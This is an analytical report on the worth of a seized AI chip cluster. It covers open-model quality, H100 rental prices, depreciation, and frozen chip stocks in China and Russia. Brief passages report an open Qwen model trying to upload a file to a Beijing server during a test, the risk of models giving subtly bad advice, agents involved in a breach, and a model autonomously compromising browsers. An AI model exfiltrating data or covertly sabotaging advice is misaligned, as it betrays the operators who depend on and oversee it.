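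For military planning, quality comes first because errors can do serious harm. Speed becomes decisive during a crisis, when staff have minutes to compare options. The B300 is still fast enough for that. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists 220 tokens per second for a single Kimi K3 session, so a 1,000-token answer takes about five seconds after a short initial wait. Planners might also run thousands of simulated engagements, which requires a large volume of output, but more runs would not correct a model that misjudged how an enemy behaves.

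A model below a certain level of quality cannot do cyber work at all, but open models have passed that level for some serious tasks. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline test in which GLM-5.3 compromised several recent versions of a widely used web browser without human help, for about $1,000 each, but failed against another browser. Defenders can use the same models. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When an attacker and a defender are looking for the same flaw, speed and quantity decide who finds it first.

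Open models may be weaker at hacking than their general scores suggest. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed hacking data from the model's training before releasing it. A state could try to restore some of that ability by fine-tuning, but it would need its own data and specialists.

Sensitive work also requires trust in the model. According to the Canadian AI company Cohere, an open Qwen model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The holder could block such uploads by disconnecting the machines from the internet, but would find it much harder to detect a model that had learned to give subtly bad advice on certain subjects.

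### If open models outgrow the chips

Large open models are growing quickly. Moonshot's largest model went from 1 trillion parameters in July 2025 to 2.8 trillion a year later with K3. The company recommends running K3 on at least 64 closely linked chips, according to SemiAnalysis. Older chips can be much slower on models this large. In SemiAnalysis' comparison, a B300 processed 5,944 tokens per second on K3, while an H200 processed 70, with each user receiving about 50 tokens per second.

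The same could happen to the B300. If the largest open models kept growing 2.8-fold a year, they would have about 22 trillion parameters by mid-2028. Stored as compactly as K3, such a model would take up 12 TB, which is too much for five B300 servers. After attrition, the cluster could run about 700 copies, each spread across six servers, but they would run more slowly because connections between servers are slower than those within a server. A cluster installed in 72-chip racks would have less of this problem, because each rack has almost 21 TB of memory on fast links, enough for the whole model.

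Compression has already offset some of the growth in memory requirements. Moonshot trained K3 to tolerate 4-bit parameters, which loses less quality than compressing a model after training. Compressing parameters to 3 or 2 bits would save more memory but usually makes the answers worse. Newer designs, including K3's, also shrink the cache.

Smaller models, often distilled from larger ones, are a more dependable solution. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A holder willing to wait that long would hardly need its servers' full memory. New designs can also make small models faster. On a desktop machine, Raschka measured Qwen4-35B-A3B running at 4.8 times the speed of an earlier Qwen model with 27 billion parameters.

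This approach lengthens the lag behind frontier models. A ministry using a model to draft letters could accept one that is a year behind, but a cyber unit facing a well-equipped opponent probably could not.

### If developers stop releasing weights

Companies that release open-weight models can stop doing so. Alibaba had published the weights of earlier Qwen flagships, but Stan reports that it kept the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max closed in November 2026. Less than three weeks later it released the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B, and the Qwen team said more open models would follow. A company can therefore remain a major open developer while selling access to its best model.

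If one company stopped releasing open models, the damage to the holder would be limited while so many others release large ones. Raschka counted ten new open designs in October 2026 alone. Government restrictions after a serious attack, or a general loss of interest in giving away expensive models, would be a greater threat because they would affect all the developers at once.

Even then, nobody could withdraw the weights the holder had already downloaded. The holder would be wise to keep copies of every strong model, including the untuned base versions, which are often better starting points for new training. If releases ended everywhere, the holder's four-month lag would grow to about 16 months after one year and 28 after two, less whatever it gained from its own fine-tuning. The model's knowledge would also go out of date, though the holder could supply recent documents with each request.

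The end of open releases would hurt military and cyber users most, because their opponents would keep improving. A 2026 model used for administration would still translate and draft as well as it did before.

### Rivals with the same models and more chips

An open model gives the holder no exclusive advantage. A rival can download it on the same day and may have hundreds of times as many chips. The rival can also get more from each chip. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports that GB300s in racks of 72 process 8,047 tokens per second per chip on K3, about a third more than the 6,083 on an ordinary B300. The worldwide supply of tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year in mid-2026, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Many rivals can also pay for closed models that are months ahead of open ones.

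How much a rival's extra compute matters depends on how many attempts a task takes. Suppose each attempt to find a flaw in a program has a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent. A holder that can run 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of finding the flaw, while a rival with ten times the compute is almost certain to find it. If the holder can run 1,000 attempts and the rival 10,000, both will almost certainly succeed, but the rival will usually find the flaw first. A better model can matter more than either budget, because a weaker model may be unable to find some flaws in any number of attempts.

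The holder can concentrate its chips on a few targets, or on systems that only it needs to protect. It can also gain an advantage by training models on private information that a rival cannot download, such as the source code of its own government's software. But if both sides attack or defend the same widely used software, the holder's position weakens every year that the rival adds chips.

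## What rental prices say about the value of older chips

Owners of AI chips can rent them out by the hour, and the rental price shows what an old chip's work is worth to customers. In November 2026, the four-year-old H100 rented for more than it had a year earlier, even though much better chips had been released in between.

### Rents since the peak

Customers can rent chips in three main ways. On-demand customers pay a posted hourly price and can leave when they like. Spot customers rent spare capacity at a changing price, and the provider can usually reclaim that capacity at short notice. Contract customers commit for a fixed period, from a few months to five years. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most of the market is contracts of six months or longer, at privately negotiated prices. Posted on-demand prices are easier to find, but providers seldom change them, so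 when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price changes.

No single public series covers the H100's whole history. Princeton CITP gives the peak price and quotes the data firm Silicon Data's figure for December 2025. The one-year contract prices come from SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists one marketplace's prices for October 2026, and *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares the prices of completed and advertised rentals for the same month. The latest figure is from *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

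| Date | H100 per hour | A100 per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, probably in the 2023–24 shortage | over $8 | – | not stated |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | – | one-year contract |
| December 17, 2025 | $2.10 | $1.35 | index, kind not stated |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | – | one-year contract |
| October 8, 2026 | $2.73 | $1.35–1.38 | on-demand, one marketplace |
| October 16, 2026 | $2.74 | – | completed rentals |
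| October 12–18, 2026 | $3.53 | – | on-demand, median of 36 listings |
| November 28, 2026 | $2.95 | – | "implied" price, term not stated |

The two mid-October figures differ by 29 percent, so comparing rows shows the change only roughly. The contract series, which is consistent, rose 38 percent in five months. The later figures suggest that rents kept rising through 2026, though they were still well under half the peak.

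The evidence on the A100 is weaker. Its rental price was almost the same in December 2025 and October 2026, but the figures come from different sources. Digital Citizen, a consumer technology site, reported that A100 rental prices rose in 2026 but gave no numbers. On the October list, the six-year-old A100 rented for half the price of an H100. It has about a third of the H100's arithmetic speed and 60 percent of its memory bandwidth, so its price was higher than speed alone would justify and slightly lower than bandwidth would.

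Renters seem to pay a lot for memory. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and EconoTimes put its late November rent at $6.88, more than twice the H100's. That gap may not last, since one version of the H200 cost only a third more than the H100 on the October list.

### Why a shortage props up old chips

Until late 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, most people in the industry expected Hopper rents to fall considerably as Blackwell arrived, because Blackwell's compute was so much cheaper. But demand grew faster than supply. Coding agents, image and video generators and open-weight models all needed more inference, while newly funded AI companies were also looking for chips.

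A memory shortage held back new supply. In early 2026, contract prices for ordinary server memory were heading toward four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their parts costs had risen, and some data center operators delayed or abandoned projects. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 Hopper chips to rent, and half the providers it asked had sold out. AI labs renewed the leases on their H100s and H200s, which kept those chips off the market. Some H100 customers renewed at the same price they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

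SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals and sells data on them, so it has some financial interest in an active market, but the later prices support its claim.

A customer who could rent any number of new chips would pay for an old one only in proportion to the work it did:

highest rent for the old chip = rent for the new chip × old chip's output ÷ new chip's output

EconoTimes put the B300's rent at $10.85 an hour in late November. On work limited by arithmetic, a B300 does about 2.5 times as much as an H100, so an H100 would be worth up to $4.34 an hour. On agentic work with large models, Epoch AI's ratios imply that a B300 in an eight-chip server does about 13 times as much, so an H100 would be worth 83 cents an hour. The H100's actual rent, $2.95, is between these two values. Many H100s are probably doing jobs where they are less far behind, such as training, where SemiAnalysis thinks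 they can still offer the best value. Others may be running large models for customers who could not get anything newer.

By the same formula, if new supply pushed the B300's rent down to $4 an hour, the most an H100 could rent for would drop to $1.60 on arithmetic-limited work and 31 cents on large-model agents. Either rent would still cover the roughly 11 cents of electricity the chip uses in an hour, so the owner would have reason to keep it running but might never recover its purchase price.

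### The depreciation dispute

Investors also care whether old chips keep earning money. A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it and deducts a share, called depreciation, from each year's profit. Suppose a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000. The company would deduct about $13,300 a year over three years, or about $6,700 a year over six. Choosing six years instead of three adds about $6,700 to annual profit for the first three years and subtracts the same amount for the next three. If the company chooses six years and the chip is worthless after three, it has overstated its profits for those first three years.

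In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accused the large technology companies of understating depreciation by using overlong schedules. Ma reported that Burry called this "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and estimated that the understatement would total $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Nvidia answered that older chips find new buyers, who use them for inference and general scientific computing. Cloud companies said their old machines were still busy, and the head of AWS claimed it had never retired an A100 server. Alpine Macro added that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. It also argued that customers could run inference on a larger number of older chips, and that Chinese buyers would take many of them, through the black market if necessary.

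Princeton CITP examined Nvidia's answer in December 2025. Its note, by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, argued that resale could justify lives of five or six years only if three conditions held:

- There had to be enough buyers. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data center products a year, far more than the usual buyers of older chips could absorb. A buyer also needs power, cooling and skilled staff, and the companies that have them are mostly the ones that would be selling.
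- New chips could not arrive faster than buyers absorbed the old ones. Kshirsagar compared Nvidia's yearly releases to Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25 to 30 percent of their value a year.
- Rents had to be high enough to repay the cost of the hardware. They had instead fallen about 70 percent from the peak, and he concluded that renters were paying for little more than the cost of operation.

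That last conclusion looks too strong even for December 2025. A rent of $2.10 an hour left almost $2 after electricity. A chip rented all year at that price would bring in about $18,400, enough to cover the $13,300 of depreciation on the three-year schedule. At October's contract price of $1.70, it would bring in $14,900, leaving very little after depreciation for staff, buildings and networks. Idle time would reduce both revenue figures.

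The 2026 price rise is stronger evidence against the note's forecast that, once Blackwell was plentiful, running H100s where power is limited would make no economic sense at any rent. Blackwell came to make up most of Nvidia's sales, yet H100 rents rose. Burry's argument also looks weaker for chips bought in 2023, which were earning more in late 2026 than a year before. At $2.95 an hour, full-time rental would bring in about $25,800 a year for each chip.

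But a six-year schedule requires those chips to keep earning revenue until 2029, and chips bought in 2026 to do so until 2032. Burry's estimate covers three years, and only the first is nearly over. Nvidia's answer hasn't been tested much either. The old chips stayed valuable because customers could not get enough new ones, and they largely stayed with the same users, so few passed down a chain of second-hand buyers. EconoTimes points out that rents don't show what the hardware would resell for. If supply catches up with demand, Kshirsagar's first two conditions will matter again.

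### Prices during the autumn sell-off

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and rents for newer chips fell from their peaks in the same weeks. Parekh (2026) collected the figures at the end of November in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. An index of actual rentals from the data firm Ornn showed that rents had fallen 24 percent for the B300 since mid-October, and 16 percent for the H200 and about 9 percent for the B200 since early November. SpaceX, which had become one of the largest companies renting out AI chips, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what its biggest customers already paid.

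The declines barely affected H100 rents. EconoTimes reported that they rose 2.1 percent in the last full week of November, when H200 rents regained 14.7 percent. B200 rents were still 48 percent higher than in late August. The declines had reversed part of a steep rise, and prices were still well above where they had been in the spring.

Share prices and chip rents both seem to have fallen because of the same worry about oversupply, so the fall in share prices probably did not cause the fall in rents. JPMorgan expected shipments of new AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, and new American rules barred Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asia, which could send that capacity to the United States. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". Faisal (2026), in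 *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*, reports that some AI startups had begun to resell rented computing time they could not use and that prices for multi-year rentals were slipping. Multi-year prices matter most for valuing older chips because they reflect what customers expect computing time to be worth in later years.

Demand could weaken too. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that token prices fell sharply in 2026 while chip rents rose. Businesses used more AI but slowed their spending on it, and the heaviest users slowed the most. An operator who pays more for chips and earns less per token has to get more tokens from each chip. An H100 produces fewer tokens than newer chips on large models, so operators would have reason to give it up first.

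### Colossus 1

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024, and it was the world's largest AI data center until 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

SpaceX had wanted to train its own Grok models at Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company tried to connect the site to two others more than ten miles away, but ran into delays on the links and an aging network. Colossus 1 also contains several generations of Nvidia chips. In a large training run the chips must repeatedly combine their results, so fast chips wait for slow ones. SpaceX kept its newer sites, which use only Blackwell chips, for its own models. The reference cluster's chips are all the same, so it would not have this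 problem by itself, but it could if the holder tried to join it to an older cluster.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, set out the terms from the two companies' securities filings. By June the lease also covered part of Colossus 2 and about 325,000 chips in all, for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. With about 730 hours in a month, the average rent was

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) ≈ $5.27 per chip-hour.

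That is more than twice the one-year contract price of an H100 in March, and close to the $5.50 to $5.80 that Digital Citizen gives for a B200 around midyear. Anthropic was paying nearly the Blackwell rate for a mixture that included many older Hoppers. It got an enormous amount of capacity almost at once, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months, which makes a lease more expensive. In *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's spending on short-term compute at $5 billion for the third quarter, and describes the SpaceX lease as a bridge until the company's long-term capacity arrives.

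Amendments through October added capacity and raised the price to about $3.1 billion a month starting in December, with a maximum of $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. Either company can give notice on one agreement starting in January 2027 and on the other starting in March. SpaceX had told regulators in June that frontier compute was so scarce that it could easily find other customers if Anthropic left.

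SpaceX may soon have to find new renters for some of its older chips. In November, Anthropic executives told analysts that the company's lease would not run past the middle of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Musk countered that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting, and on a much larger scale. SemiAnalysis then reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23 percent below the market price. Musk replied that Google also wanted more capacity. A rent of $5 an hour is still high for a Hopper-generation chip, but either side can leave in 90 days, so two or three years of rent at that level are far from certain.

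### What market rents mean for a seized cluster

At $10.85 an hour, the reference cluster's 40,000 B300s would earn about $3.8 billion in a year of continuous rental. That is $95,000 per chip, nearly twice the $50,000 assumed earlier for a GB300 and its share of a rack. Rents that repay the hardware in under seven months indicate a severe shortage, and they should fall once suppliers can meet demand. At $4 an hour, the cluster would earn $1.4 billion a year.

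Rental income doesn't restore the holder's position against its rivals. The rental price is what a customer will pay for one more hour of computing, and it can rise even while everyone else adds chips. Between late 2025 and late 2026, the H100's rental price rose roughly 40 percent, while any fixed stock of H100s lost more than half its share of world compute.

A holder under sanctions might not be able to collect the rent. Foreign companies that used the seized chips could face American penalties, and few of those able to pay $3.8 billion a year would take the risk. For such a holder, the market price matters mainly as what it would have to pay to rent the same computing elsewhere. That cost is low for small jobs. Translating the state archive of 10 million pages would take about 30 H200s for a day and cost around $5,000 at November's rent.

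If sanctions also prevent the holder from renting computing abroad, market prices no longer set limits on what its chips are worth to it. A cyber operation or military planning exercise could be worth far more than $10.85 per chip-hour, and the holder would have nowhere else to run it. But it could not sell its idle hours, so once its ministries had all the computing they could use, the remaining chips would earn nothing.

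## What happened to chip stocks that export controls froze

Export controls have frozen two stocks of AI chips, one in China and one in Russia. The share of world compute held by China's A800s and H800s fell by more than 90% within about two years of the ban on their sale, and Russia's leading supercomputers have dropped far down the world ranking since 2021. Both stocks kept doing useful work, and some of the chips in China trained models that competed with the best American ones.

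### The size of the A800 and H800 stock

In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 there instead, which were as fast at AI arithmetic but had slower links to neighboring chips. Each could exchange 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100. The slower links kept them within the rules until October 2023, when the government stopped using link speed as a test and banned both.

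Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates imply a stock of about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. At 0.32 H100e per A800 and 1 per H800, that is 155,000 H100e, about 1.5 times the reference cluster. Summing the low and high ends of the quarterly estimates gives a range of roughly 120,000 to 190,000 H100e. The H800 estimate depends heavily on the chip's price, which Epoch AI assumes was $25,000 to $35,000. One article it cites gave street prices of up to $69,000, though Epoch AI doubts that the highest ones were typical. If Nvidia charged more than Epoch AI assumes, it sold fewer chips.

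The next table compares the stock with the world totals used earlier. The last column assumes that 5 percent of the chips failed each year.

| Date | World total (million H100e) | Share before attrition | Share after attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.57 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| End of 2025 | about 20 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| September 2026 | about 42 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

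The first share is too high because the 2023 total omits several makers and all sales before 2022, including the A100's first year and a half. Epoch AI estimates that the missing makers accounted for less than 10 percent of production in early 2024, and probably a smaller share before that. If the missing chips added 20 percent to the 2023 total, the frozen stock's share would have been about 8 percent.

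Without counting attrition, the share halved every 6.5 months from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, or every 7 months with the larger starting total. In 2026 it took a little over 8 months to halve, as growth in the world stock slowed. These rates match the share formula but aren't independent evidence for it, because both use Epoch AI's sales estimates. The Chinese stock is more helpful for checking whether chips lose their usefulness as fast as they lose their share.

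China's total supply of AI chips kept growing. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s there from February 2024 until another ban largely ended the trade in April 2025. The H20 has only 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, but its greater memory and bandwidth make it suitable for inference. In Epoch AI's sales table, these chips amount to about 224,000 H100e, and Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 amounts to about 710,000. The combined total is six times the frozen stock, without counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI also expected legal sales of the H200 to China in 2026.

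### What Chinese developers did with the chips

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, fourteen months after the ban. According to its technical report, the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, about 1.3 percent of the frozen stock measured in H100e. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours:

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,360 hours, or 57 days.

DeepSeek calculated the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The company noted that this figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. Buying the 2,048 H800s would have cost far more, about $61 million at $30,000 each, the middle of Epoch AI's price range.

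V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did about as well as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. The access effect helps explain how so few chips could do this, since training methods had improved a great deal in the previous two years.

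The slow links were the H800's main weakness, and DeepSeek's engineers designed V3 around them. The model is a mixture of experts, so its chips have to send tokens to one another at every layer. The engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced traffic between servers. They also had the chips exchange data while calculating, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage the exchange. Most of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers. This work took unusual skill, and weaker engineers would have got less from the same chips.

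DeepSeek then used H800s to run V3 and its reasoning model, R1. The company reported that over one day at the end of February 2025, the service used an average of about 1,800 H800s to process 608 billion input tokens and generate 168 billion output tokens. Each chip generated over 1,000 tokens per second on average, although individual users received only about 20 per second. At the same rate, all 116,000 H800s could have generated nearly 11 trillion tokens a day.

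Other Chinese developers also reported using H800s well after the ban.

| Date | Model | Reported use of H800s |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Full training on 2,048 chips |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning, with 512 chips for the R1-Zero experiment |
| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | Reinforcement learning on 512 chips for three weeks |
| July 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 | Training of a trillion-parameter model, number of chips not published |
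| September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Running costs measured on chips serving users |

In the last entry, almost two years after legal sales ended, DeepSeek was still using H800s to serve its newest model, which did not exist when Nvidia sold the chips. By then the frozen stock's share of world compute had fallen to close to 1 percent, about as fast as the formula implies.

However, developers who report using H800s for one run may also have used other chips for experiments or synthetic data without disclosing it. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips, only about 10,000 of them H800s. Companies with H800s also had little reason to publish failed projects. The table therefore shows what the best teams could do with these chips and probably overstates what a typical owner achieved.

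Newer models have also become awkward to run on the H800, which has the same 80 GB of memory as the H100. Kimi K3's parameters alone would fill at least three eight-chip servers. Owners can still run smaller models, but running the largest open ones will be harder than it was in 2025.

### Russia's supercomputers in the world ranking

Russia's stock of advanced chips is much smaller, but controls have cut it off for longer. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced chips to Russia, and Nvidia stopped selling there in March. By then Yandex, the country's largest internet company, had built three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov. Sberbank, the largest bank, had Christofari and the newer Christofari Neo.

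All five appear in the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest known supercomputers published every June and November. The list ranks machines by how fast they solve a large system of equations using 64-bit numbers. One petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

The November 2021 ranks come from RUSSOFT's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021), the November 2022 ranks from TOP500 (2022), and the June 2026 ranks from TOP500 (2026). The Moscow Times (2025) gave Chervonenkis's June 2025 rank, and OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026) reported the latest positions.

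| List | Chervonenkis, 21.53 petaflops | Galushkin, 16.02 petaflops | Lyapunov, 12.81 petaflops | Christofari Neo, 11.95 petaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 19 | 36 | 40 | 43 |
| November 2022 | 25 | 44 | 47 | 50 |
| June 2025 | 79 | – | – | – |
| June 2026 | 101 | 134 | 161 | 167 |
| November 2026 | 107 | 140 | 172 | 181 |

The list keeps a machine's submitted speed until the owner sends a new result, so these machines fell in the ranking only because others passed them. They fell slowly in the last six months, when just 27 new systems joined the list, the lowest number ever according to TOP500 (2026).

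Machines in countries without sanctions fell just as fast. ARCHER2, a British research supercomputer, ranked 28th in November 2022 and 107th in June 2026, while Chervonenkis went from 25th to 101st. Any supercomputer drops this way if its owner does not upgrade it. Sanctions mattered because Russian owners added nothing to the list afterward. Russia had seven systems on it in November 2021, and five of those remained in November 2026. Kazakhstan, by contrast, now has two clusters of H200s on the list, one just behind Chervonenkis and the other ahead of Galushkin.

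Nebius, the former Dutch parent of Yandex, is an even closer comparison. It sold the Russian business in 2024 and became a cloud provider outside Russia that could buy Nvidia's chips. The Moscow Times reported in June 2025 that a new Nebius supercomputer in Iceland, ISEG2, had entered the list in 13th place. Its theoretical peak was 338 petaflops, more than eleven times Chervonenkis's 29. Chip supply was not the only difference, because Nebius also had access to foreign capital, but the Russian company could not have bought such a machine openly at any price.

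### Why the ranking understates the decline

The combined performance of the TOP500 systems rose from about 3,000 petaflops in November 2021 to 19,570 in November 2026. Chervonenkis's share of that total fell from 0.7 to 0.11 percent, a half-life of about 22 months. The TOP500 is a poor measure of AI compute, though, because world AI compute has grown much faster, partly in clusters whose owners never submit a result.

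AI chips have also stopped improving at 64-bit arithmetic, which is what the list measures. A B300 is far slower at it than an A100, because Nvidia used the space on the chip for low-precision arithmetic instead. The reference cluster's 64-bit peak would be about 50 petaflops, less than twice Chervonenkis's.

OpenNET lists 1,592 A100s in Chervonenkis, 1,088 in Galushkin and 1,096 in Lyapunov. Together they provide about 1,200 H100 equivalents (H100e) of compute, the same as 480 B300s or 1.2 percent of the reference cluster. The three machines accounted for about 0.003 percent of the AI compute sold worldwide by September 2026.

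Russia also has systems that are not on the list. Antipov, in *Суперкомпьютеры России*, a blog post from October 2026, describes several:

- MSU-270, at Moscow State University, has a stated speed of up to 400 petaflops on AI work. The university has not published the precision, but at dense 8-bit this would be about 200 H100e.
- An unnamed bank started using 22 servers with H100s in 2026. With eight chips in each, that would be 176 H100e.
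- The online retailer Ozon has two clusters for search, recommendations and advertising, which it rates at 20 petaflops each, also without giving the precision.
- The Higher School of Economics has added H200s to an existing research machine.

The H100s and H200s must have reached Russia after the sanctions began, since Nvidia had barely started shipping the H100 in 2022 and introduced the H200 later. So Russia's stock was not completely frozen. But the known additions are small, and the bank's new cluster has only about a third of Chervonenkis's 8-bit speed. Nobody outside knows how much the Russian government or its military has bought without announcing it.

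### What the Russian machines still do

Yandex's *Supercomputers* describes the three machines as dedicated to machine learning for services such as search, an AI assistant and film translation. They were still doing this kind of work in late 2026, when drones attacked the company's data centers. Antipov reports that the Sasovo site, which housed Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, shut down on October 8 after serious damage, and that the Vladimir site, which housed Galushkin, shut down on October 11. Many of Yandex's services became unavailable.

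On October 26 Yandex announced that all three supercomputers had survived and that it was moving them to separate new locations. The company told Российская газета that they would continue to support its services and train large language models (*"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках*, 2026). CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026) reports that Yandex gave no date for restarting them. The November ranking still included all three while Yandex was moving them.

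Yandex had an obvious reason to reassure its customers, and it has not published how many of the 3,776 A100s still work. But it moved the machines when they were five years old, so it presumably expected to use them for years more. An operator with plenty of new chips might have scrapped them.

Other old Russian machines are still useful too. Antipov describes Sberbank's two machines as systems for training AI models across many chips, and one of them, Christofari, uses V100s, which are a generation older than the A100. Moscow State University's Lomonosov-2 has dropped off the TOP500, but scientists still use it.

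### How far these cases carry over to a seized cluster

In both countries the chips stayed useful for years after their share of world compute became very small. The same should be true of the reference cluster, because continued usefulness depends mainly on the hardware lasting and on better models becoming available. The B300 should also age better than the H800 at running models, because it has more memory and supports 4-bit arithmetic.

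DeepSeek's success is a weaker guide to what the holder of a seized cluster could do. The reference cluster has about 49 times the 8-bit speed of the chips that trained V3 and could repeat the run in 28 hours at the same efficiency, but the holder would probably lack engineers like DeepSeek's. Before the ban, China had many experienced engineers and several companies that competed to hire them and learned from one another's published work. Chinese developers could also test ideas on other chips and rent more capacity when they needed it, while the holder of a truly frozen stock has to fit research, training and everyday inference onto the same machines.

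The frozen Chinese chips were always split among many companies, so no company could use all 155,000 H100e for a single run, as the holder of the reference cluster could with its 100,000. But the companies tried different things with their chips, and a few did very well. A single state agency would make fewer attempts and might allocate the chips badly.

Russia is closer to a real freeze, because the controls lasted longer and domestic makers offered no good substitute. But its operators owned their machines and had years of experience with them. TOP500 lists Yandex alongside Nvidia as a manufacturer of Chervonenkis and Galushkin, so Yandex's engineers knew the servers well enough to repair much of them. A seizing state would lack these advantages, and the cluster's former operator could withdraw its staff, documentation and passwords on the day of the seizure.

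The reference cluster is also much larger, which limits the comparison. A few thousand A100s need only a few megawatts, and their owner can buy second-hand spare parts or move the chips to another building after an attack. The reference cluster needs more than 110 megawatts, and few countries have an empty site with that much power and cooling. Its operators would also have to replace far more failed parts each year. At 5 percent attrition, the cluster would lose 2,000 chips in its first year, more than Chervonenkis has in total.

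Chinese and Russian operators have not published how many of their chips failed, how many they repaired or how much they bought through intermediaries, so neither country's experience gives an attrition rate. Yandex's machines make it more plausible that a cluster can run for four or five years without the manufacturer's official support, but they are not enough evidence to tell whether annual losses would be 3 percent or 9 percent.

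## How falling value changes the incentive to seize a cluster

China and Russia lost their chip supply because other governments cut it off. A state that seized a foreign cluster would cause its own cutoff, so it would have to weigh the chips it took against the newer ones it would no longer receive.

### Adding up the cluster's value

The two totals below are illustrative. Their unit is one year of the reference cluster's work, valued as of the day of the seizure.

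In the first illustration, value follows the cluster's share of world compute, as it might for a state competing with rivals that keep buying chips. If the world stock grows 2.5-fold a year and 5 percent of the chips fail, each year starts with 38 percent of the value of the year before. Over all future time, the cluster yields

1 ÷ (ln 2.5 − ln 0.95) ≈ 1.03 years,

so everything it will ever give is worth about one year of use at the starting value.

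In the second, value follows absolute output, and the holder runs the cluster for six years. Only attrition reduces the total:

(1 − 0.95⁶) ÷ (−ln 0.95) ≈ 5.2 years.

| Year after seizure | Value if it follows share | Value if it follows output |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Second | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Fourth | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Fifth | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Sixth | 0.01 | 0.75 |
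| Total | 1.03 | 5.2 |

If the world stock only doubled each year, the first total would rise to 1.3 years. If value followed the cluster's share of agentic inference capacity, which recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, the total would be less than eight months. The second total treats an operation as equally useful in every year. Better models would get more answers from each operation, but a ministry that already had enough answers might not value the extra ones much.

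### What the host would give up

Suppose the host has also been promised 40,000 of the newest chips at the end of every year, starting in 2026. The first delivery would be Rubins, at about 8.8 H100e each. The speed of Nvidia's main chip rose about 1.7-fold a year between the A100 in mid-2020 and Rubin in August 2026. If that pace continues, each later delivery would bring about 1.7 times as much compute as the one before. A host that seized the cluster would keep the first column of the table and lose the other two.

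| End of year | Seized cluster (H100e) | Delivered that year (H100e) | All deliveries still working (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100,000 | – | – |
| 2026 | 95,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| 2027 | 90,000 | 600,000 | 930,000 |
| 2028 | 86,000 | 1.0 million | 1.9 million |
| 2029 | 81,000 | 1.7 million | 3.5 million |
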